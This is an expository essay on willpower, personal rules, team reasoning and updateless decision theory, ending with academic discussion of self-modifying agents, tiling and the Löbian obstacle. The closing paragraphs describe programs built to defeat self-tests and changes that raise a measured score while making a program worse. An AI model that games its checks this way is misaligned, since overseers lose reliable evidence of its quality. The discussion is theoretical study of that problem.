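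Some philosophers attribute the power of resolve to the resolution itself. Richard Holton holds that a resolution pairs an intention to act with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. Gold adds that a person who remembers resolving to refuse a second biscuit can infer that they probably now want one, because they made the resolution expecting to want it.

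Gold also objects to the idea that resolute choice is rational because it best serves the agent's concerns. The tempted self has concerns too, and eating a second biscuit serves them. A defender must explain why the person's lifelong concerns should outweigh those of the moment. If the reason is that lifelong concerns are broader, the defender must also explain why humanity's concerns, which are broader still, should not outweigh them.

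### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has developed an account of willpower in which the tempted self does have something to gain by holding out. Suppose the choice between 60 units now and 100 a year later comes up every year, and that the person considers the next five choices together. Always taking the smaller reward is worth

60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 137,

and always waiting is worth

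100 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 145.

Someone who would take the 60 if this were the only choice would therefore wait if one decision settled all five. The decision must cover at least four choices, because with three, taking the 60 each time is worth 110 in total and waiting is worth 108. Grouping choices makes no difference to someone who discounts at a constant rate, because they would rank the two rewards the same way in every pair.

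In reality the person decides only about today. They would most like to take the 60 now and wait on every later occasion, which is worth 60 + 95 = 155. A recovering alcoholic reasons like this when planning one last binge before giving up drink tomorrow. Ainslie answers that the drinker has no good reason to expect tomorrow to be different, because tomorrow's self will be much the same person and can tell itself the same story. If giving in today means giving in every time, the real choice is between 137 and 145.

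Waiting today can be worthwhile even if today's choice doesn't fully determine the later ones. The four later choices are worth 95 if the person waits each time and 77 if they never do, a difference of 18. Waiting today gives up 10. So it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of waiting on the later occasions by more than 10/18, for example from 0.2 to anything above 0.76.

Later selves, unlike copies, remember what the earlier ones did, so waiting now can lead to more waiting later. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this as a reason to wait.

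The mechanism works best when a lapse is easy to recognise. A person who breaks a rule never to drink knows it, but a person whose rule is to drink sensibly can have a third glass and decide that tonight it was sensible. Later selves then have little basis for judging whether the rule was kept.

### Reputation with oneself

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004) propose a reason why later selves would learn from a lapse. People don't know exactly how much willpower they have, and they remember what they did better than how strong the temptation felt. So they judge their own character from their record, much as a stranger would.

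A simplified version shows how this can give a weak-willed person a reason to behave well. Suppose that someone is either strong-willed or weak-willed, and before being tested thinks the two equally likely. They count everything after today at half its value. Tomorrow they can start a project that costs 3 units of effort at once and pays 10 later if they finish it. A strong-willed person always finishes, and a weak-willed person finishes half the time. If *q* is the chance of finishing, tomorrow's self will start only if

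½ × 10 × *q* > 3,

which means if *q* is above 0.6. Someone who knows they are weak-willed puts *q* at 0.5 and doesn't start. Someone who still thinks the two equally likely puts it at 0.75 and does.

Today a weak-willed person feels a craving and can tell from its strength that they are weak-willed. Tomorrow they will remember only whether they gave in. If they did, tomorrow's self will know it is weak-willed, because strong-willed people never give in, and it will not start the project. Yet even a weak-willed person would gain an average of 5 − 3 = 2 units by starting it. Today's self counts that gain as 1 unit, so it will resist any craving worth less than 1 to protect tomorrow's confidence. If tomorrow's self had only an even chance of remembering a lapse, today's self would resist only cravings worth less than half a unit.

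This kind of trust depends on some ignorance, because tomorrow's self starts the project only if it has forgotten how strong the craving was. Forgetting can also make people too strict with themselves. Someone with a good reason to skip a day of exercise might exercise anyway, for fear that they will later remember skipping but forget why. Bénabou and Tirole explain some compulsive behaviour this way.

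In *Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) models a day self who makes commitments and a night self who has reason to honour them because the two will interact again. For example, the day self might decide whether to go out in the evening, and the night self whether to stop after one drink.

| | Day self gets | Night self gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
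| Go out and stop at one drink | 2 | 2 |
| Go out and keep drinking | −1 | 3 |

On a single evening, the night self would keep drinking, so the day self stays at home and both miss an outing they would have enjoyed. If the situation recurs every day, and the day self will never go out again after a night of heavy drinking, the night self has to weigh one heavy night against all later outings. If it multiplies the value of each successive evening by *d*, stopping every night is worth 2/(1 − *d*) and one heavy night is worth 3. Stopping is at least as good when *d* is 1/3 or more.

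The model treats the night self as one continuing player, though each round is a different night. Tonight's self may care less about later evenings than about its own. If it gives all later evenings half as much weight, the threat of staying at home can stop it from drinking only if *d* is at least 1/2. If it doesn't care about them at all, it will drink no matter what *d* is. So the threat works only on a self that already cares about its successors.

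### The person as a team

Gold applies team reasoning, an idea economists developed to explain cooperation in groups, to a single life. In team reasoning, a member of a group asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and then does their part of the best joint plan. Similarly, a person's present self can ask what the person as a whole should do, and then do its part.

Her main example is Jo, who can study or rest on each of two days before an exam. A day of study lowers how Jo feels that day by 3 units and raises how Jo feels on exam day by 5. Each self cares about the others but gives double weight to its own experience. The table shows the resulting payoffs for the selves on day one and day two, in that order.

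| | Study on day two | Rest on day two |
|---|---|---|
| **Study on day one** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Rest on day one** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so selves who reason separately both rest. If both reason as parts of one person, they study.

However, in this version a self doesn't need team reasoning to cooperate. Each day of study costs the person 3 and brings 5, so any self that simply added up everyone's experiences would study, even if it expected the other to rest. Gold thinks this misses something, because people rarely start a demanding plan if they expect to abandon it. She therefore changes the exam so that Jo passes, and gains 10, only by studying on both days. The total for all three selves is then 4 if Jo studies twice, −3 if she studies once and 0 if she never studies. If *p* is the chance that the second self will also think as part of the team, the first should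 study when

4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0,

or when *p* is above 3/7. Gold suggests that many temptations are like this, because people want a result they can notice, such as fitting into a particular dress.

The figure of 3/7 depends on the assumption that a second self outside the team will rest. With the double weighting of the first example, it would study, because after a first day of study it counts a second day as a loss of 6 for itself and a gain of 10 for the person. The second self needs persuading only if it counts its own experience at more than 3⅓ times that of the others. Requiring both days of study therefore produces much of the effect that Gold attributes to team reasoning, at least for selves who are only moderately selfish.

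Team reasoning also provides an answer to Thoma's objection that the person who no longer sees the point of working at the conference owes nothing to an earlier self. Gold grants that if the two selves are considered separately, the later one may override the earlier one's preferences. But both are also parts of one person, whose judgement about the trip may not have changed. A later self that thinks as part of the person is carrying out a plan that it also judges best, not repaying a debt to the earlier self.

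On this account, an intention saves effort because the earlier self works out the plan and stores it in memory, as a football coach works out tactics and tells each player what to do. Remembering the plan may also remind the tempted self that it is part of a longer life. But Gold doesn't think a self must see itself as part of a longer life to choose rationally. A self takes on its aims by identifying with the moment or with the person, and only then can it reason about how to achieve them. If it identifies with the moment, eating the second biscuit is rational too. She thinks an argument for resisting must come from something other than reasoning about means and ends.

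### Why should the last self cooperate?

The last self has no successors whose trust it could lose. Suppose the person knows that no more choices will follow the series of five yearly ones. By the third year only three choices are left, and taking the 60 each time is worth 110, while waiting each time is worth 108. The third self would take the 60 even if its choice determined the remaining two. The second self can foresee this, so neither it nor the first self has anything to gain by setting an example. The same reasoning works against the night self if the day self knows which evening will be their last.

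Ainslie's rules and de Font-Reaulx's repeated game therefore need a future without a known end. People often have one, since they seldom know which temptation will be their last. A rule about drink may also support a person's confidence in other rules, so that breaking it weakens that confidence even when there will be no more chances to drink. But these replies show only that the last self is rarely sure it is the last, and they give a self that is sure no reason to resist.

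Bénabou and Tirole's model works with a shorter future. In the simplified version, the weak-willed person resists a craving for the sake of a single project the next day. They still have only an even chance of finishing that project, because their reputation can't affect anything after it.

Resolute choice and team reasoning can give the last self a reason to cooperate, because neither relies on what later selves will do in return. A resolute person drinks Kavka's toxin even if they will die that evening, provided they judge that the plan was worth adopting. But a last self, like the loser of Omega's toss, can reject the standpoint from which cooperating makes sense.

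A tempted self that has successors may instead claim to be an exception. On Ainslie's account, an exception is safe if later selves could not easily use the same excuse. Someone who drinks champagne at their only daughter's wedding can expect to be sober the next week, but someone who drinks because they had a hard day cannot, because there will be many more hard days. A tempted person wants to believe that today is like the wedding, so it helps to decide in advance which exceptions to allow.

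### When distrust sustains itself

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that selves can fail to cooperate even when they share an aim. One of its characters, Dean, thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late to work. He would get more done if he rested, but he doesn't trust tomorrow's self to use the rest to work hard.

A simple case brings out the structure. An endless series of selves each choose an act that pays 2, 1 or 0. They all want the same total, in which each payoff counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it. The best policy is always to take 2, for a total of 2/(1 − *d*). But suppose that each self expects all its successors to take 0 forever once anyone has taken 2, and to go on taking 1 otherwise. A self that takes 1 then expects

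1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*),

and a self that takes 2 expects 2 and nothing more. Taking 1 is at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more. With *d* at 0.9, the selves settle for a total of 10 when they could have had 20.

The post's standard for such a pattern is local rationality, which means each self does the best it can, given its beliefs, in the situations that actually arise. The selves in this example meet that standard, and their beliefs may even be correct, if later selves really would take 0 after a 2. But no self ever takes 2, so taking 0 afterwards doesn't have to make sense for the selves to be locally rational.

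The bargain wouldn't hold, because no self has reason to carry out the threat of taking 0. Suppose one self takes 2 anyway. The next self is then supposed to take 0, but it expects only zeros to follow whatever it does, so by taking 2 it gains 2 and loses nothing.

The one-shot deviation principle from game theory covers such cases. Suppose payoffs are bounded and the players discount the future at a constant rate. If no self could gain, after any history, by changing only its own act, then no larger set of changes could improve the plan either. Since all these selves want to maximize the same total, the plan must be the best one available from every point onwards.

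We can check this directly. Suppose that after every possible history each self responds as well as it can to correct beliefs about its successors. Let *m* be the lowest total, or the limit of the lowest totals, that the selves could expect after any history. A self can always take 2, and what follows is then worth at least *m* to its successor. Its own total is therefore at least 2 + *dm*, whatever has happened before. Since this is true after every history, *m* itself must be at least 2 + *dm*, and so

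*m* ≥ 2/(1 − *d*).

But 2/(1 − *d*) is the most that anyone can get. Every self must therefore take 2, and the pattern of distrust collapses.

For selves with a shared aim, lasting distrust therefore requires a mistake or a readiness to act against that aim. The earlier selves may wrongly expect the later ones to take 0, and never find out because they never take the risk. With *d* at 0.9, a self that takes 2 gives up a secure 10 for 2 plus a chance of 18 more, which it gets if its successors respond by taking 2 forever. The risk is worth taking only if the probability of that response is above 0.44. With *d* at 0.6, the probability need only be above 0.17. A patient agent has more reason to be cautious, because it has more to lose if the distrust is justified.

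Alternatively, the later selves might really carry out the threat. The post notes that people sometimes punish when it no longer serves a purpose, and suggests that a self-image might make such threats credible. Someone who sees themselves as untrustworthy, for instance, might give up completely after one lapse. A better self-image could do the opposite. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who they are, without calculating what later selves will infer from a drink. The post offers this as a conjecture and does not yet prove a theorem about it.

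If the selves have different aims, distrust can still pass the stricter test. In an endless series of choices between 60 now and 100 a year later, suppose that all later selves will take the 60 whatever happens today. Today's self then compares 60 with the delayed 100, which it values at 50, and takes the 60. Every later self does the same, whatever earlier selves have done. Each self is right about what the others will do and responds rationally. Someone in this position can't break the pattern by thinking more clearly about what they want. They need a reason to expect later selves to choose differently.

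### Experiments on linked choices and resolve

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested whether grouping choices makes people more patient. They gave students a series of five weekly choices between a smaller amount of money at once and a larger amount a week later. The students chose the larger amount substantially more often when they had to decide for all five weeks together than when they decided one week at a time. The effect was greater when the reward was pizza instead of money.

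A group decision of this kind binds the later selves, so it shows that people judge linked choices differently from single ones, as the totals of 137 and 145 predict, but not that they can link choices by resolve alone. Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing that when they only suggested to students that their present choice might indicate how they would choose later. This also made the students more patient, though less so than the group decision did. Ainslie and John Monterosso later found that rats, too, waited for larger rewards more often when one choice settled three trials. Since rats presumably have no self-image, grouping must have some effect that doesn't depend on it.

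Monterosso and colleagues (2002) studied how trust breaks down between people. Pairs of players took turns in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters sometimes gave a player false reports of the partner's moves. False reports of defection disrupted established cooperation more than false reports of cooperation disrupted established defection. If successive selves respond to one another in the same way, one lapse will reduce a person's confidence more than one success restores it. But the players were dealing with strangers, whom they could suspect of bad faith. A person looking back on their own lapse may remember what led to it and be more forgiving.

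John Hey and Luca Panaccione (2011) studied how people with dynamically inconsistent preferences plan. Participants divided a sum of money between the possible results of one chance event. After learning the result, they divided what they had left between the possible results of a second event. Naive, consistent and resolute planners would generally divide the first sum differently, so Hey and Panaccione could infer which type best fitted each participant. They classified the majority as resolute, a significant minority as consistent and few as naive.

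This suggests that some people do make resolute choices. However, the classification depends on a particular model of how people weigh risks, and participants made both decisions in a single session, with no craving to overcome in between. People who can stick to a plan for dividing money may still give in to a craving.

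## When a later self may reopen the bargain

A later self might depart from a bargain because it gives in to temptation, or because it thinks, sometimes correctly, that it knows better than the self that struck the bargain. Whether it may reopen the terms depends on what has changed.

Sometimes the later self has learned only which of the cases covered by the bargain came about. The scientist now knows that it is a scientist, and the loser of Omega's toss knows that the coin landed tails. Either might refuse to keep the terms, but neither has found a fault in them, because the terms already covered its case. The scientist's values have also changed, but the agent made the bargain because it expected that change.

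A later self has a stronger case for reopening the bargain if it learns something that nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent joined the patron's scheme believing that the patron never misjudges anyone, and the scientist then discovers that the patron is right only 60 per cent of the time. Paying is the better policy only if the patron is right more than 70 per cent of the time, so the agent would have wanted both selves to refuse if it had known this. The musician could make the same complaint, so the scientist is not objecting only out of self-interest.

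Values can also change in ways the bargain did not provide for. The agent might become a monk who cares about neither research nor music, and no one considered the monk when setting the terms.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

An agent can also learn something important just by thinking. Suppose Omega uses the ten-thousandth decimal of pi instead of a coin. An even digit counts as tails, so Omega asks for $100, and an odd one counts as heads. Before calculating the digit, the agent thinks even and odd are equally likely, so it favours a policy of paying, as it did with the coin. It then calculates the digit and finds that it is 8.

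*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent that must settle on a way of deciding before it becomes able to calculate such a digit. This agent probably wants to pay even when it sees a proof that it has lost.

When the agent chose its policy, it did not know the digit, so it could not have taken into account which of the two selves was impossible. This answers the objection that the coin could have landed heads but the digit could never have been odd, so the self that finds an odd digit, unlike the musician, could not have existed.

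Omega's offer is less clear. If the digit were odd, Omega would have to work out what you would do after correctly calculating that it was even, but you could never correctly calculate that an odd digit was even. Omega could imagine giving you a wrong answer that you didn't check, or altering the result inside your head. These methods might lead to different predictions, and the offer doesn't determine which is right. The problem goes away if Omega picks the digit's position at random, because you might then really have faced an odd one.

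Even if the offer is clear, the agent must decide how much of its knowledge to set aside when it bargains. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because zero is even. Someone who thought zero was just as likely to be odd would want a policy of paying, but they would also decide badly whenever arithmetic was involved, so it would be absurd to defer to them.

Or suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same digit. It would have paid $10,000 a week if the digit had been odd. If each dollar is worth as much as the last, the self that didn't yet know the digit approves of the hundredth payment as much as the first. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 for the sake of a possibility it ruled out long ago. Anyone who thinks the agent should eventually stop paying must allow it to stop deciding from that earlier self's standpoint.

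### The price of committing early

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to swerve. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin imagine a driver, Alice, whose opponent predicts her policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent keeps going, the opponent will keep going and she gets −1, but if her policy is never to swerve, the opponent will swerve and she gets 0.

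Alice therefore gains by committing early, unless the opponent is too likely to be reckless and never swerve. If the probability of that is *p*, committing is worth −10*p* and being ready to swerve is still worth −1, so committing is better only if *p* is below 0.1. If she commits before thinking about reckless drivers, and *p* is really 0.3, she can expect −3. If both drivers rush to commit, they crash.

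Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond better to the facts, but others may exploit its responsiveness. Committing early avoids this but leaves the agent stuck with the beliefs it had at the time. The agent cannot learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

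The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn whatever it likes, as long as it reacts as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the past self still has to decide which information should affect which actions before thinking the matter through. Agents who start with different beliefs will decide differently, and may then fail to cooperate.

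Another commenter proposes that the agent update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. This agent pays Omega when the bet depends on a coin flip but not when it depends on a digit of pi, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepts that it will lose money in mathematical cases, which seem rare. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto doubts that we can sharply separate what we learn by reasoning from what we learn by observing. Soto also worries that other agents might exploit one that always acts on its calculations.

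Exploitation is a serious worry for drivers playing Chicken, but less so for the scientist and the musician, who cannot threaten each other. If they commit early, the main danger is that they will be stuck with poor beliefs about the patron.

### Thinking a little before choosing a policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise in which the agent thinks briefly and then chooses a policy for using whatever it works out later. The savings agent might study the patron's scheme for a week and then adopt the policy "pay, unless I find that the patron is right less than 70 per cent of the time". Under that policy, the scientist would not have paid a patron who was right only 60 per cent of the time.

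In the mathematical mugging, this agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate in the time it allows itself before choosing a policy. If it allowed itself less time, it would also pay when the digit was easier to calculate, but it would base its policy on cruder beliefs. Demski calls this a real trade-off and offers no principled way to choose how much time to allow. Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start, but Demski replied that an agent's first beliefs are not good enough to recognise them.

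Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could first think, even more briefly, about how to use its early thinking. Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much too soon, but leave more for a very early and foolish self to decide. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent would already have to know which information it was better off without.

The agent also cannot improve its policy after choosing it, unless the policy itself allows for that. A policy that requires the scientist to check the patron's reliability won't help if the real problem is one the agent never considered.

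### What an agent can plan for, and what it should leave until later

An agent can decide in advance how to respond to observations, such as finding that it has become a scientist or that the patron asks for 20 units. But to choose a good plan, it also needs estimates, such as how much its willingness to pay affects the patron's judgement. It gets these by thinking, and it reacts to them without having planned how.

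An agent could try to plan for every estimate it might make, but it would then need more estimates to compare the longer plans. Even ten yes-or-no observations lead to 1,024 situations, and an action in one could affect what happens in another in about a million ways. So every plan rests on some thinking that the agent did not plan for.

This is a reason to leave some decisions until later. Let V(*a*) be the value that the later self will place on action *a*. If the agent expects those later estimates to agree on average with its own, then

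max E[V(*a*)] ≤ E[max V(*a*)].

On the left, the agent picks the action that looks best now. On the right, it waits until it knows more, then picks the action that looks best.

Suppose the patron is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time, and both selves will learn which before they have to answer. If the agent decides now that both should pay, it gains 25 units if the patron is 90 per cent accurate and 5 if the patron is 50 per cent accurate, an average of 15. Deciding now that both should refuse also gains 15 on average. If the selves wait until they know the patron's accuracy and then follow whichever policy is better for both, they gain 25 in either case. The patron has to judge what each self would do after learning this accuracy, not just what the agent intends today.

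Waiting is sensible if, for every action, committing to it now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to place on it. This condition can fail in two ways:

- *Someone responds to a commitment but cannot predict a later choice.* If the patron cannot judge character and gives 50 units only to people who have signed a contract to pay 20, signing gains 30 and waiting gains nothing.
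- *The later self will predictably misjudge the action.* For example, it may ignore what its willingness to pay would have gained for another possible self.

The same approach suggests how much of its knowledge the agent should set aside when bargaining. When an action matters only for its future effects, the agent should use its present beliefs. When the action matters because of what would have happened if things had gone differently, the agent should use the beliefs it held when it last could still commit itself and did not yet know how things had gone. Even earlier selves knew less, and would usually have been willing to leave the decision to a better-informed successor.

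Under this rule, an agent pays in a bargain that depends on the ten-thousandth decimal of pi if it could have bound itself before calculating that digit. It doesn't pay in one that depends on whether zero is even, assuming it has known that zero is even for as long as it has been able to make commitments. The rule alone does not end the weekly payments, since the relevant self approved of all of them. But the rule need not be absolute, and an agent that keeps a promise when one life is at stake may break it when many are.

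### When the agent never considered a possibility

Macé and colleagues examine what Alice should do if she committed herself without having thought of reckless drivers. The possibility occurs to her only when she sees her opponent keep going. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores it and keeps going too. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to a reckless opponent at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best. If that probability is 0.3, she swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would expect −3. If it is 0.05, she keeps going.

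An ordinary opponent can take advantage of this by continuing to drive straight so that Alice will think of reckless drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no way of handling new possibilities can always be both safe from such tricks and best by the probabilities one should have started with. They prefer the second and accept that others will sometimes take advantage.

A reader objected that an agent gives up value whenever it can revoke a commitment. The reply, in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, was that the agent loses nothing in expectation if we calculate with the probabilities it should have had. That is a good answer as long as the agent reconstructs those probabilities honestly. An agent that became a scientist and wants more money could easily persuade itself that it should always have thought it was very unlikely to become a musician. When it reconstructs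 the probabilities, it should therefore ignore anything the bargain already provided for, including the fact that it became a scientist.

Suppose the savings agent's future is not yet settled and it can still move the money when it realises that it has a 0.2 chance of becoming a teacher. One popular rule keeps the old probabilities in the same ratio. The scientist then has a probability of 0.48 and the musician 0.32, and if the teacher wants a separate fund, the weighted Nash rule divides the money 48, 32 and 20. But if most people who become teachers would otherwise have been scientists, the scientist's probability may need to fall by a larger proportion than the musician's.

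### When values change

Macé and colleagues do not settle whether an agent should be open-minded about its values too. That question is harder because a self with new values may only be able to report that it now wants something else, while a self with better information can often explain to the earlier self why the terms were a mistake.

Some of Pettigrew's characters would welcome a change in their values. Giang values seriousness in everything, but would like to care about it slightly less. If he comes to enjoy frivolity, he can reopen plans he made when he was more solemn, and his earlier self would approve.

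Deborah, by contrast, can conceive a child now, while she has a virus that would very probably cause the child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait three months. She much prefers to wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange them for any other. She can foresee this, but it hardly gives her a reason to conceive now, because a later self's approval does not show that the earlier self chose well.

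It is not always clear whether someone's values have changed or they have learned something. Pettigrew's Cheragh knows that if she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until the novel no longer meets them. She has some reason to accept that later verdict now if she will have learned to recognise good writing, but less if only her taste will have changed. The same question arises for the monk who wants to reopen the savings bargain, and the agent may have no neutral way to settle it.

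### Trusting a later self's beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen formulated the reflection principle in 1984 to describe how a person should regard their own future beliefs. If you suppose that you will later give a statement *A* the probability *x*, you should now give it the probability *x* on that supposition:

P(*A*, given that P′(*A*) = *x*) = *x*,

where P is your present probability and P′ your later one. It follows that your present probability should equal the average of the later ones you expect. Suppose the savings agent will take an aptitude test. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the result will raise its probability of becoming a scientist to 0.8, and a 0.4 chance that it will lower it to 0.3. The average is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6, the same as its present estimate.

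The principle has exceptions. You should not defer to a later self who will have forgotten what you know, or who will be too drunk to judge whether they can drive. Sleeping Beauty may be another exception. If she should think the probability of heads is 1/3 whenever she wakes, then on Sunday she knows she will later believe this, but she should not believe it yet, because her later self will have lost track of the day.

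Even when the principle applies, it does not settle whether a later self should keep a bargain, because the self who loses in the Omega case and the earlier self may agree on all the facts.

### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

An agent that wants more certainty might try to prove that its later self will act well. *Seeking Collaborators* describes this as the problem of when one intelligence can trust another, and usually studies it through self-modifying agents. A property *tiles* if agents that have it will preserve it in the successors they create.

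An agent that relies on proof alone faces what *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It knows that the successor will have proved each action safe, but to conclude that the actions are safe, it also needs to know that whatever those rules prove is true.

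Löb's theorem implies that a consistent reasoner cannot prove in general that its own proofs, or those of an equally strong successor, are reliable. By the theorem, if a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A theory that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

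*Working through a small tiling result* shows how this affects a simple program. The program must accept any chocolate it is offered, and must approve only successors whose whole line of successors will also accept chocolate. It approves any successor it can prove is good in this sense. To approve an exact copy of itself, it would have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good, which it can't do.

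The solution is to weaken the requirement, so that a program counts as good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it approves is *provably* good. The program can now approve its copy, because the copy approves only successors that it has proved good. But the program still rejects some apparently harmless successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof exists, and it still cannot show that its own proofs are reliable, so someone outside has to trust them.

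Logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of relying on proof, and improves them the longer it runs. According to a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, it comes to trust its later self roughly as the reflection principle requires. Conditional on its later self giving a statement the probability *p*, it gives the statement a probability of about *p* now. But this holds only in the long run, and the method may make many mistakes first.

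### Recent work on trusting successors

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a 2025 theorem by Demski and two co-authors about agents that use the first version of updateless decision theory. Such an agent never strictly prefers self-modification over its best other option, provided that its beliefs are consistent and it knows all their logical consequences. Self-modification must also bring no benefit beyond that of choosing the same actions without it. A patron who rewards only signed contracts would violate this last assumption.

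The newer work weakens the requirement that the agent know every logical consequence. If the agent loses at most ε by misjudging how its later choices will fit with its present one, it can expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. Under further assumptions, the average gain shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But an average can hide serious mistakes. An agent that went badly wrong on every decision whose number is a perfect square (the first, fourth, ninth and so on) would make 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions, and its average gain from modifying itself would still approach zero. The result therefore gives little assurance about a bargain that possible selves must keep only once.

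*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than exact proof. The savings agent could similarly let a later self reopen the bargain only if that self passes a test of good judgement.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a test always reaches a verdict, it must sometimes reject a real improvement in a program or approve a change that isn't one. The proof constructs a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A randomised test that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

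A test can be reliable if it only has to measure the performance of a limited number of candidates over a limited time. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of changes that each raise the measured score while making the program worse. People cannot test themselves this way, but they can learn what a test rewards. A scientist whose judgement has passed review every year for ten years may still be a worse judge of the bargain than the agent who made it.
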